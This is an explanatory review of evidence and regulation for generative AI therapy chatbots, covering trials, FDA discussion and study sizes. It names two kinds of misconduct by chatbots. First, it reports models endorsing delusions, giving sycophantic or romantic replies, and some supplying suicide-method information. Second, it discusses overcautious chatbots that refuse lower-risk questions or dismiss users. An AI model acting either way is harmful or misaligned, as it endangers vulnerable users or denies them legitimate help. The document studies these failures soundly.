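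Many of the 14 trials also had little to do with therapy. Zhang included hybrids, an English-speaking course in China that measured students' anxiety, and a study in which ChatGPT helped explain knee surgery to patients. The trials' average effect on problems such as depression and anxiety was 0.30. The prediction interval, which estimates the range of the true effect in a new setting, ran from −0.85 to 1.67. A new chatbot could therefore plausibly do considerable harm or a great deal of good.

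The 20-trial analysis found a smaller effect on depression (0.21) and no significant effect on anxiety. The depression effect is about 1.2 points on the PHQ-9, close to the average for scripted chatbots. A stricter statistical method widened the interval for depression enough to include zero. Therabot's benefit therefore looks unusually large, and a company shouldn't expect another generative chatbot to match it.

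The evidence has grown more in quantity than in quality. Fourteen of the 20 trials had a high risk of bias and only two had a low risk. Few followed people for more than three months, and the trials reported little about safety. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a 2026 paper, also concludes that most AI mental health projects are still pilots or feasibility studies, often with small samples and no control group.

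Some pilots are getting longer. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025) followed 299 adults who used Slingshot's chatbot, Ash, for up to a year. Clinicians reviewed the automated guardrails, which may help the company find failures. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether Ash caused any change in users' symptoms.

Researchers have not settled on what control group to use in these trials. Therabot did much better than a waitlist, while Limbic Care did no better than a workbook, and the difference in controls could explain much of that gap. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* (Druart, Faria and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to review the controls used so far.

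### What is still untested?

Trials of generative chatbots can measure how often a model writes an unsuitable reply to someone with clinical-level symptoms, which trials of scripted chatbots cannot. The 13 corrections in the Therabot trial are a better starting point for estimating that rate than any number of uneventful conversations with Woebot. The trial also shows that people can improve substantially without a decision tree controlling the order of the exercises, at least when staff are monitoring the conversations.

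None of these trials compared the same therapy in generative and scripted form, so none shows that composing replies works better than selecting them. The hybrid Woebot trial made that comparison, but its researchers didn't report symptoms. The nearest substitute for a scripted version is the workbook in the Limbic trial, and the chatbot did not relieve depression or anxiety more than the workbook did.

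The main gap in the safety evidence is that neither the Therabot trial nor the Limbic trial tested a generative chatbot with high-risk people who used it unsupervised, as may happen with a public app. In the Therabot trial, staff were ready to step in when someone mentioned suicide. The Limbic trial had no clinician guiding participants, but it excluded people who reported a risk of self-harm.

The models have changed too. Limbic ran its trial in June and July 2024 and published the results in January 2026. The ChatGPT group in the ChatMind trial mostly used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced with newer models.

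## Which harms of generative chatbots could scripted trials not have shown?

Generative chatbots have built on users' delusions and returned their declarations of love, and trials of scripted chatbots could not have shown either harm. The newest models tested make such mistakes much less often than models from 2024 did. Progress has been uneven, though, and replies can still get worse as a conversation goes on.

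### General assistants and therapy products

Most of the reported deaths and lawsuits involve general-purpose assistants, especially ChatGPT. *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports on a suit a Canadian mother filed in June. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old. *'Tell Everyone:' A Man Died by Suicide After Talking to ChatGPT* (Cole, 2026) describes a 40-year-old who had allegedly become emotionally reliant on the chatbot. These are allegations, and a lawsuit presents one side's account.

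The pattern doesn't show that therapy products are safer. More than 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week by late 2025, while Woebot had about 1.5 million users in total. If both harmed people at the same rate, there would be about one Woebot case for every 500 ChatGPT cases.

For *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (2025), Moore, Grabb and colleagues wrote ten messages that someone with delusions, suicidal thoughts, hallucinations, mania or obsessive-compulsive disorder might send, and a rule for judging the reply to each. GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, replied appropriately less than 80% of the time, even with instructions that summarized good clinical practice. Five commercial therapy chatbots replied appropriately about 50% of the time, and 16 human therapists did so 93% of the time.

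Noni, the only chatbot in the test from a dedicated therapy platform, did worst, at about 40%. This rests on only ten replies, four of them good, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Two of the other chatbots were called "Therapist" on platforms where people can publish their own versions of a model. Users therefore can't tell much from a therapy label about how much clinical work went into a product.

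### Agreeing with delusions

The models performed worst on delusions. GPT-4o responded to them appropriately only about 45% of the time. When a user claimed to be dead, the researchers required the reply to say that the user was probably alive, and every LLM failed to do this.

That rule is strict. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) summarizes clinical guidance on psychosis, which advises acknowledging a person's distress without endorsing the belief, and questioning the belief only cautiously. A neutral "tell me more" might therefore be defensible. Noni's reply was worse because it sympathized with the user's "difficult feelings after passing away".

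*Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, a study led by Elaine Shen, compared ChatGPT's replies to 79 psychotic and 79 ordinary statements (Washington Times, 2026). The odds of an inappropriate reply were 43 times as high for psychotic statements in the free version, 14 times as high with GPT-4o, and 9 times as high with GPT-5. Odds ratios can sound more dramatic than the underlying percentages. For example, if 5% of ordinary statements got an inappropriate reply, an odds ratio of 9 would mean that about 32% of psychotic ones did. That would still be a serious problem, and the researchers called the rates "unacceptable in a clinical or public health context", according to Psychiatric News.

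Later results depend heavily on the model. Aquilina and colleagues simulated 4,200 conversations in which a user became steadily more distressed, with and without a delusion. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed the delusion to some degree in fewer than 5% of replies. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did so in 41% to 61% of theirs. A company could build a therapy product on any of these models.

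Simulated users' delusions also made some models less likely to suggest help. By the end of each conversation, the user was talking about self-harm, suicide or harming others. At that stage, the open-weight model OLMo-3-7B directed users to outside support in 37% of its replies when they had no delusion and 8% when they had one.

The models had detected the distress. When the researchers told them to assess it before replying, they rated it as moderate in at least 88% of cases, whether or not the message contained a delusion. This weakens the argument that a chatbot that understands its users better will also be safer. Asking the models to assess distress didn't stop them from endorsing delusions. Asking them to check for a delusion and then decide how to respond did help, but some models were poor at that check, and OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of delusional messages.

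### Hopelessness and harmful information

In the 2025 test by Moore and colleagues, models replied appropriately to suicidal messages about 80% of the time. In one message, a user who had just lost a job asked for factual information that could help with a suicide attempt. GPT-4o expressed sympathy, suggested professional help and then supplied the information. Two of the five therapy chatbots also gave it.

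*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. Each model received a conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply, which another LLM scored. GPT-5.4 facilitated harm in fewer than 1% of replies, compared with 6.7% for GPT-4o and 11.6% for a recent version of xAI's Grok. But GPT-5.4 actively discouraged self-harm or violence in only 63% of the replies scored for doing so.

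A product built for therapy can be more cautious than a general assistant. *Beyond Simulations* put 30 questions about suicide to Ash, Slingshot's generative therapy chatbot, and to three GPT-5 models. Ash answered directly 11% of the time, compared with 54% to 68% for the GPT models. Direct answers aren't always harmful, because the questions varied in risk. On the six questions that clinicians had rated very high risk, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 almost never answered directly, while GPT-5.1 did so 14% of the time, mostly because of one question. On the five rated high risk, Ash never answered directly, but the GPT models did so between 34% and 79% of the time.

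Hopelessness is harder to test because a harmful reply may contain nothing that a filter would catch. If a user says no treatment will ever work, a reply that agrees may sound kind. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, looked for this kind of problem in 810 conversations between nine chatbots and simulated users with psychiatric conditions. The risk was highest when a supportive reply reinforced the thinking behind the user's condition. The chatbots gave fewer concerning replies to users with depression than to those with psychosis or mania, but more than to those with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

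The simulated users were trying to provoke bad replies, so the results reveal weaknesses but don't show how often ordinary users encounter them. The scoring is also imprecise. Ratings from 27 clinicians correlated at only 0.49 with the automated scores. The clinicians agreed with one another even less (0.41), so the software was about as reliable as a single clinician.

Results from other simulations are easy to overstate. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* cites a study in which 34.4% of simulated users' interactions with character-based chatbots led to "measurable psychological deterioration". That figure is a program's estimate of how a person might have answered questionnaires afterward, not a measurement of harm to real people.

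### Do replies get worse in long conversations?

Many safety tests use a single message or a short exchange, which can miss problems that develop gradually. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to the conversations in DelusionEval, the rate at which chatbots failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

This may be partly because models tend to continue a conversation in the way it has already gone. After the researchers accounted for how often the chatbot had already behaved in the same way, an extra 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and lowered the rate at which the chatbot discouraged harm by about the same amount. Aquilina and colleagues suggest that every delusional claim a model leaves unchallenged makes it harder for the model to object later. In their simulations, longer runs of unchallenged claims went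 with fewer offers of help, although this is only a correlation.

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages from a user slowly developing psychosis, one for each day of a simulated month. Four models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, never treated the user as possibly ill. Six others did so only from day 21 or later. Each model had only one conversation, so another run might have gone differently.

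404 Media describes a similar test that used a single 116-turn conversation. GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini were the riskiest, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were the safest.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations. This and the DelusionEval result could both be true, because OpenAI's published example concerns requests for self-harm instructions, which the model only has to refuse. A model could keep refusing those requests and still become less likely to talk someone out of hurting themselves.

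People in trials have used chatbots far less than the heaviest real users do. The conversations behind DelusionEval contain 391,562 messages, or roughly 20,000 per person, counting the chatbot's replies. The average in the Therabot trial was about 520. Moore, Grabb and colleagues also point out that the Therabot trial screened out people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, the people most of these tests simulate.

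### Emotional dependence

People can grow attached to a scripted chatbot, but a generative one can respond to that attachment in new and personal ways. In DelusionEval, Grok wrote such replies, such as expressions of romantic affection, 53.4% of the time, compared with 27.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 11.1% for GPT-5.4. Larger models aren't always better, as Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much smaller than Opus, did so 13.6% of the time.

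How often this harms anyone is much less clear. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles, reports that emotional dependence correlates with psychiatric symptoms. Dependence might make symptoms worse, or people who are already lonely or depressed might rely on chatbots more. Trials of scripted chatbots can't show which, because those chatbots couldn't respond to affection the way generative ones do.

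### Invented facts and medical advice

Apart from the corrections in the Therabot trial, there is little evidence on invented facts and medical advice, and much of it comes from single cases. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* covers a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on his mental health treatment.

The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* warns that chatbots may give advice that conflicts with a patient's clinical care. The clinicians who reported the case thought the chatbot had contributed to their patient's decline, but they didn't consider it the main cause of the psychosis.

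### What happens when the model changes?

One update can greatly change a chatbot's replies while the product keeps its name, as Tessa did after its upgrade. In October 2025, OpenAI compared a new version of GPT-5 with the August version on conversations it had chosen for their difficulty. The share of replies that met OpenAI's standards rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis, mania and similar problems, from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance.

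OpenAI produced those scores with its own software and its own definition of a good reply. Clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from the new version than from GPT-4o, so about half or more remained. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

Updates can also make a model worse. In DelusionEval, the rate of delusional replies rose from 32.3% with GPT-4 Turbo to about 50% with its successor, GPT-4o, then fell to 15.6% with GPT-5.4. The table shows how often each kind of reply appeared.

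| Type of reply | Original conversations | GPT-4o, retested | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional, such as endorsing a false belief | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Sycophantic, such as exaggerating the importance of the user's ideas | 62.2% | 35.5% | About 21% |
| Relational, such as expressing romantic affection | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | Under 1% |

Comparing GPT-5.4 with the original conversations would exaggerate the progress. The researchers picked those conversations because they contained bad replies, so almost any new attempt would look better. GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, did much better when retested. Delusional replies still fell by more than two-thirds between the last two columns, which are the fairer comparison. Small differences mean little, because the automated judge matched human ratings only 78% of the time.

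Weilnhammer and colleagues found that newer versions of other companies' models were also generally safer than older ones, although Grok was an exception. The newest models in any of these studies are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released other models since.

### How often do users show signs of crisis?

OpenAI estimates that in a given week, 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% may be unusually attached to the chatbot. Platformer calculated that these percentages represent about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, respectively. If 1% of the suicidal group got a dangerous reply, that would be 12,000 people a week.

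OpenAI's percentages include people who show signs of a problem, whether or not ChatGPT contributed to it. They are also uncertain because, when a condition is rare, even an accurate detector can flag more healthy people than ill ones. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially.

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. They found 28 patients (0.013%) whose chatbot use had, according to the notes, worsened their psychosis. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode.

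The true share could be much higher, because a case counted only if a clinician learned about the chatbot and wrote it down. The 215,712 patients also include many who may never have used one. Bergson and colleagues say their figure converges with OpenAI's, but the similarity doesn't mean much, because theirs covers patients over more than three years and OpenAI's covers users in one week.

The researchers also note that 24 of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. That fits the evidence that GPT-4o was too agreeable, but more than half of the study period came after the release, so a constant rate would have put about 16 cases in that period. ChatGPT also gained many users over those years. The researchers acknowledge that their study can't establish cause.

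Case reports are even weaker evidence. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations from 19 people who volunteered because they felt a chatbot had harmed them. Nobody can calculate a rate of harm from this group, because it excludes users who weren't harmed and those who were harmed but didn't come forward. A Danish review of patient records, described by PsyPost, found cases in which chatbots had reinforced false beliefs, encouraged self-harm or worsened eating disorders. The review is similarly limited because it depends on what clinicians happened to record.

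As with Woebot, it is hard to tell what would have happened without the chatbot, because some of ChatGPT's many users would die by suicide even if it had no effect. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that reported cases can suggest how chatbots might worsen psychosis but can't establish that they do.

A single conversation log can still show that a model wrote a dangerous reply, and therefore that a safeguard failed, even if nobody can tell whether the reply changed what the person did.

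### Can a chatbot be too cautious?

Many people say that generative chatbots help them. Moore, Grabb and colleagues describe a survey of US adults with mental health conditions who used LLMs. Almost half had used them for mental health support, and more than half of those found them helpful, while 9% had received dismissive, incorrect or offensive replies. In another survey, some users of the companion app Replika said it had helped keep them from acting on suicidal thoughts. Like the accounts of harm, these are people's own judgments about what the chatbot caused.

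LLMs also seem better than scripted chatbots at recognizing an obvious problem. In *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, GPT-4 and Claude identified the main risk in every written case, including cases of partner violence, but were less reliable at judging the severity of suicidal thoughts and self-harm. In *Exploring the potential of ChatGPT as a digital advisor*, 20 doctors and psychologists posed as patients in crisis and rated ChatGPT's helpfulness and appropriateness above 8 out of 10, although its replies to psychosis scored lower.

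Users could lose some of this help if developers made their chatbots refuse too often. Ash never gave a direct answer to 20 of the 30 questions in *Beyond Simulations*. Clinicians rated only 11 of the 30 as high or very high risk, so at least nine of the 20 were less risky. Someone worried about a friend might ask a less risky question like these and get nothing useful.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the safest models in *Lost in Delusion*, but it was more dismissive of users' feelings than GPT-5.5, which was about equally safe. In the 30-day test, Haiku advised the user to step away from the chatbot on day 3, when the user had described only mild oddities, and gave the same advice on 28 of the 30 days. GPT-5.1 eventually recognized the psychosis too, but it stayed supportive and never suggested stepping away. It isn't obvious which approach is better. A user who trusts the chatbot might accept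 its advice to see a doctor, or might feel rejected and stop talking to anyone.

General safety training can also interfere with therapy. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* argues that this training makes models agreeable, while effective treatment is often structured and sometimes uncomfortable. For example, a therapist treating a phobia may ask the patient to face what they fear, and a chatbot that always reassures people would undermine that exercise. A test that counted only dangerous replies would miss this problem, and it would give a perfect score to a chatbot that refused to discuss anything.

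## What evidence would a generative chatbot need for the same claims?

The evidence a generative chatbot needs depends on what its maker claims and who will use it. A maker that claims only to help people unwind doesn't have to prove that its app treats depression. But some users will be depressed or suicidal, so the maker still needs evidence that the replies are safe. The FDA has started to discuss what it might ask of makers of generative medical devices, but it hasn't set any requirements. A study would need a few thousand people to rule out fairly rare harms, which is many times the 210 in the Therabot trial but a tiny share of a popular app's users.

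### How the evidence grows with the claim

The table suggests a reasonable minimum for four claims. It is not a legal standard.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| General wellness | "Helps you unwind after a bad day" | Tests showing that the chatbot handles crises safely and stays within its purpose |
| Relief of symptoms | "Eases low mood and worry" | The same tests, plus a randomized trial with an active control and counts of harm in both groups |
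| Treatment of a diagnosed disorder under a clinician | "Treats major depression alongside your usual care" | A trial in people with the diagnosis, with longer follow-up and proof that alerts reach the clinician |
| Treatment without a clinician | "Treats major depression at home" | Evidence that people do as well alone as with supervision, including people at higher risk |

Stronger claims of benefit should require stronger evidence, because they give people more reason to rely on the product, perhaps instead of another treatment. The safety evidence required should depend more on who uses the chatbot and what it can write than on how strong the claim is.

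An active control gives people something credible to do, such as a workbook or a similar app. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025) explains that people in behavioral health trials often improve on a placebo. The control should therefore match the product in every respect, including time spent and ease of use, except for the therapeutic element.

To sell a product without a prescription, the company must also show that people can use it safely and effectively on their own, without a clinician. A company that already has clearance for a prescription version would probably need to submit a new application.

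### What did the FDA's advisers recommend?

In November 2025, the FDA asked its advisory committee about a hypothetical LLM that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy. Patients would use it alone at home. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the advisers thought such a device could give people earlier and broader access to therapy, especially in rural areas. They wanted a clinician to examine each patient first, partly to look for other causes such as substance use, and to agree on a plan in case the symptoms got worse.

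The advisers doubted that a waitlist was a good control. A waitlist has some merit here, because many people who would use the device would otherwise get no treatment. But it doesn't control for participants' expectations, and it is less realistic than it used to be, because people without a therapist can now talk to ChatGPT. For many of them, the most useful comparison might be with a general-purpose chatbot.

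The committee was more comfortable with treating mild symptoms than moderate to severe depression. This leaves developers with a difficult choice, because chatbots have had almost no average effect on people with few symptoms. People with more severe symptoms have the most to gain, but a bad reply could also harm them the most.

Evaluation could start with close supervision and relax it as evidence accumulates. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the official minutes, records support for this stepwise approach. The advisers also wanted trials to exclude as few people as possible, measure daily functioning as well as PHQ-9 scores, and report how often the device missed a safety problem.

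The FDA then asked how the evidence should change if the maker widened its claims. The advisers would consider sale without a prescription only for people already diagnosed with mild depression. They wanted evidence as strong as for supervised use, a reliable way to confirm the diagnosis, and long-term safety data. If the device also diagnosed depression, they wanted its diagnoses to agree closely with clinicians' and extensive randomized trials. They thought a device that diagnosed and treated several conditions would carry the highest risk, and people already use general-purpose assistants in roughly this way.

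The committee also wanted independent investigators to run the trials over a "substantial duration", but the summary doesn't specify how long. The committee suggested that an unsupervised device should perform as well as one with human involvement. For children and adolescents, it wanted large trials led by specialists and was very uncomfortable with any unsupervised use.

Outside speakers disagreed about how strict the FDA should be. Diana Zuckerman, president of the research group NCHR, argued that 510(k) review was inappropriate for these devices and that the other routes should require randomized trials. She also doubted that patients who avoid therapy would heed a product's warnings. Thomas Hull of Slingshot, which makes Ash, argued that existing rules address the main risks of generative wellness products. Nicholas Jacobson, who helped develop Therabot, opposed rules that tie a product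 to a single diagnosis or always require a prescription, because many patients have several problems at once.

### The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published on August 18, 2026, covers all of medicine. The paper is not guidance, even in draft, and it proposes no change in policy. Covington's law firm alert, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), warns that a formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and key guidance took several more years.

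The consulting firm Innolitics, which helps companies prepare FDA applications, has published a detailed account of the paper. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA would place each function of a device on a grid with two axes:

- **What the software does.** At the low end, it gives information without recommending anything. Further along, it steers the user toward an action, then acts under a clinician's supervision, and finally acts alone.
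- **What happens if someone relies on a wrong output.** The consequences range from limited to severe.

Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy ranks low on the grid. Advising someone with chest pain about whether to go to the emergency department ranks high, even though the software only provides information. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't lower a recommendation's rank.

A therapy chatbot is hard to place on the grid because one conversation can move across much of it. A user might begin with a breathing exercise, then ask whether to stop taking an antidepressant. The FDA would assess conversations as they realistically develop, which should catch such shifts.

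Covington notes that the grid also leaves open which products are devices, how much testing each region requires, and how the regions correspond to the existing device classes.

Before release, the maker would benchmark the finished product, including its instructions and filters, not just the underlying model. The FDA lists ten elements, and the maker would choose among them based on the product's purpose and risk. The examples in the right-hand column apply these elements to a therapy chatbot.

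| Element | What a tester might check |
|---|---|
| Recognizing danger and escalating | Does it respond when hints about suicide grow stronger over several days? |
| Staying within scope | Does it decline to set a medication dose but still discuss sadness? |
| Expressing uncertainty | Does it avoid telling a user confidently that they have bipolar disorder? |
| Clinical knowledge | Does it carry out a thought-challenging exercise correctly? |
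| Gathering information | Does it ask about safety before suggesting that a fear is exaggerated? |
| Handling numbers | Does it add up a PHQ-9 score correctly? |
| Communication | Does it use plain language and avoid pressuring the user? |
| Robustness | Are replies as safe after 500 messages, or when the user rephrases? |
| Performance across groups | Does it understand different dialects and levels of literacy? |
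| Acting through other software | Does it get a person's approval before a step that nobody can undo? |

Under this scheme, sending everyone to the emergency department would count as harm and refusing too much would count as a failure, so a developer couldn't get a perfect score with a chatbot that avoids every difficult subject.

The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. The FDA describes five approaches, in order of increasing rigor:

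1. Run the device on inputs from past patients.
2. Run it silently during real care, without letting its output affect anyone.
3. Have trained actors play patients.
4. Ask clinicians to judge its output on real cases.
5. Run a prospective study, which could be a randomized trial.

The two least demanding approaches have a problem when used for a conversation. In *Early Lessons on What It Takes*, David Giese (2026), a partner at Innolitics, argues that a chatbot's reply changes what the user says next, so a developer can't replay an old conversation through a new model. That is true of whole conversations. Old transcripts can still test the next reply, as DelusionEval showed, but they can't show where the conversation would have gone.

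A maker could compare the device with a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". This standard is sensible for ordinary replies but less so for rare, dangerous ones. A chatbot could write better replies than the median therapist 999 times out of 1,000 and still encourage a delusion in the remaining case.

In *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), Adrienne Lenz, a regulatory expert at a law firm, notes a more basic gap: the FDA doesn't explain how makers should set the requirements from which they would derive a passing score. Ten benchmarks are of limited use until someone decides how many crises a chatbot can miss and still pass.

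### Can monitoring after release replace evidence before it?

The paper's most contested idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before release if the maker monitors the device closely afterward. The maker could repeat the benchmarks periodically, ask independent clinicians to review a sample of real conversations, and watch for declining performance.

Innolitics strongly supports this. It argues that a trial tests one version of a model in one group of people, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. It also notes that trials can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Innolitics has a commercial interest in easier routes to market, but its point about unpredicted failures is correct.

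At the 2025 committee meeting, Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen argued the opposite. He said the FDA too often evaluates problems only after approving a product, and that it should examine possible changes in a model's behavior before release. He also worried that companies could use FDA authorization to shield themselves from harmed customers. Zuckerman questioned how an understaffed agency could oversee the monitoring. Even Giese, who expects the FDA to require monitoring routinely, says it is unclear how the agency would enforce that requirement.

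The trade makes sense only for evidence that monitoring can provide. A company can't realistically run a trial large enough to detect a harm that affects one user in 50,000, so it has to look for such harms after release. But monitoring without a control group can't show whether a chatbot makes depression worse. In Lenz's experience, the FDA's device center has been reluctant to make this trade, although earlier guidance allowed it.

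The FDA took comments until October 19 and received more than 500, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two-axis grid but wants the FDA to refine it. The business group warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

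Health care providers are more concerned about who is responsible. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want technology companies to answer for the safety and performance of their products, because the companies are best placed to evaluate them. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work.

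Commenters split in a similar way when the FDA asked earlier about monitoring AI devices after release. According to MedTech Dive, patients wanted stronger reporting, while device companies wanted the agency to use its existing rules. The FDA does not appear to have turned the discussion paper into draft guidance since the comment period closed.

### How do the published frameworks compare?

Researchers have proposed several other ways to evaluate these chatbots. Each covers part of what a maker needs to know.

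| Framework | What it assesses | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| FDA's competency-based approach | Ten kinds of skill and safety, then performance in realistic use | Passing scores and sample sizes |
| Clinician-style credentialing | The development team, sample transcripts and continuing performance | How often rare failures occur |
| Levels of autonomy | How much the software does without a person | Whether it does it safely |
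| Simulated users open to outside testers | Replies in crises and unusual cases | How often real users meet those cases |
| VERA-MH | Replies to users who may be suicidal | Other harms, such as delusions or dependence |
| Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale | How competently a session delivers CBT | Whether the patient improves |

Speakers at the 2025 meeting proposed three of these frameworks. Patricia Areán, a former division director at the National Institute of Mental Health, suggested credentialing chatbots somewhat like clinicians. Andrew Trister of the health technology company Verily adapted the six levels of autonomy used for self-driving cars. Two speakers from MIT wanted the FDA to require companies to allow independent testing of their chatbots with simulated patients.

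The comparison with clinicians appears in both Areán's proposal and the FDA's discussion paper. It is appealing because nobody tests a doctor on every case they might see. An exam samples their knowledge, and examiners assume that someone who passes can handle similar cases. That assumption is weaker for language models. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, told the committee that models outperform physicians on licensing exams but can answer impossible questions with high confidence. A person who can explain how to assess suicide risk will usually recognize an obvious crisis, but a model may not, so developers have to test both abilities.

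Testing with simulated patients is probably the most useful of these methods for finding failures, because developers can repeat it cheaply and without using private conversations. They also need evidence from real people to estimate how often failures happen in practice.

### Four stages of testing

A company could gather this evidence in four stages, giving the chatbot to more people at each stage only if the evidence from smaller groups justifies it.

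The company should run simulated conversations with the exact product it plans to release, including the model version, instructions, filters and crisis messages. Some should last hundreds of messages, because replies can get worse as a conversation gets longer. The simulated users should include people who only hint at danger, such as a child describing abuse or someone with an eating disorder asking for diet tips.

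If software scores the conversations, independent clinicians should check a sample, including conversations that passed. If the software caught every dangerous reply, 3,000 conversations with no recorded failures would rule out a true rate above about 1 in 1,000. If it missed half of them, the same result would only rule out a rate above about 2 in 1,000.

**Supervised use.** Trained staff should then read real conversations and step in when necessary, as they did in the Therabot trial. If 3,000 people each received 260 replies, staff would have to read 780,000 replies. At 10 seconds each, that would take about 2,200 hours, or a little more than a year of work for one person, which is expensive but feasible.

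Staff could later read only the conversations that software flags and a random sample of the rest, to find out what the software misses. If clinicians found no serious failures in 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged conversations, the rate among all unflagged conversations would probably be below 1 in 1,000.

The best control in a randomized trial would be a scripted version of the same product, as in the trial of the hybrid Woebot, with the same exercises and crisis procedures. If no scripted version exists, a workbook with the same exercises is a good alternative.

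Researchers should count deterioration and serious events in both groups, using definitions and questions they set in advance. They should also measure dependence, which few trials have done, by asking whether users see less of their friends, put off other treatment, or become distressed when they lose access. Time spent in the app is not enough to show dependence, because heavy use can mean that someone is doing their exercises or that they can't stop talking to the chatbot. The trial should probably last at least six months and follow users for a while after access ends.

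**Monitored release.** The company could then offer the chatbot to the public in stages. Areán mentioned stepped-wedge designs, in which groups get access at different times, usually in random order, and people still waiting serve as a temporary control group. This would be far more informative than counting complaints. The company should also give users and clinicians an easy way to report harm, and publish the results.

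### What Limbic has already tested

Limbic's phone-based therapy agent, Unpacked, shows how some of these stages can work. Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* reports that the FDA's TEMPO pilot, which Limbic has joined, is for clinician-supervised devices that pose no serious risk, and that patients must give special consent. Licensed clinicians review Unpacked's sessions and receive safety alerts, and people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders or eating disorders can't use it.

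Because of these limits, Giese considers the consequences of an error "limited". That seems optimistic, because depression can worsen during treatment.

Giese also describes a study of Limbic's technology that *Nature Medicine* published in March 2026. Researchers randomly assigned 227 people with concerns such as low mood to one session with a human CBT therapist, an ordinary LLM, or the same LLM inside Limbic's system of checks and instructions. Twenty-two clinicians rated the transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted each session. Limbic's system averaged 4.5 on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, compared with 3.2 for the ordinary LLMs, and also outscored the human therapists.

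This is strong evidence that the system can conduct a competent session, but it provides little evidence about whether patients get better and none about what happens after months of use. The volunteers had also said they were not at risk of harming themselves.

The tests of individual parts are less reassuring. The software that detects suicidal thoughts or a risk of abuse to others had an F1 score of 0.69. F1 combines the share of risky messages the software catches with the share of its alerts that are correct. A score of 0.69 could mean that both shares are 69%, or that the software catches 90% of risky messages but only 56% of its alerts are correct. The second would be much safer, so a maker should report both numbers. Clinicians who supervise each patient provide some protection either way.

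Limbic then used an LLM to rate 19,674 real conversations from 8,920 users, after checking its ratings against those of clinicians. The users averaged only 2.2 conversations each, and the ratings measured the quality of therapy rather than harm. If Limbic had followed up all 8,920 users and found no serious failures, it could have ruled out a rate above about 1 in 3,000 users.

### How many people would the studies need?

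The number of people a study needs depends on the question. The table assumes a standard deviation of 5.75 PHQ-9 points, as in the first Woebot trial. For comparisons between groups, it also assumes the usual 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the specified size) and 5% two-sided significance.

| Question | People needed |
|---|---|
| Do serious failures affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 users? | About 3,000 users with no failure |
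| Does depression improve by 2 points more than in the control group? | About 130 per group |
| Does depression improve by 1 point more? | About 520 per group |
| Does deterioration rise from 10% to 15%? | About 680 per group |
| Do serious events rise from 1% to 2%? | About 2,300 per group |
| Do serious events rise from 1% to 1.5%? | About 7,700 per group |

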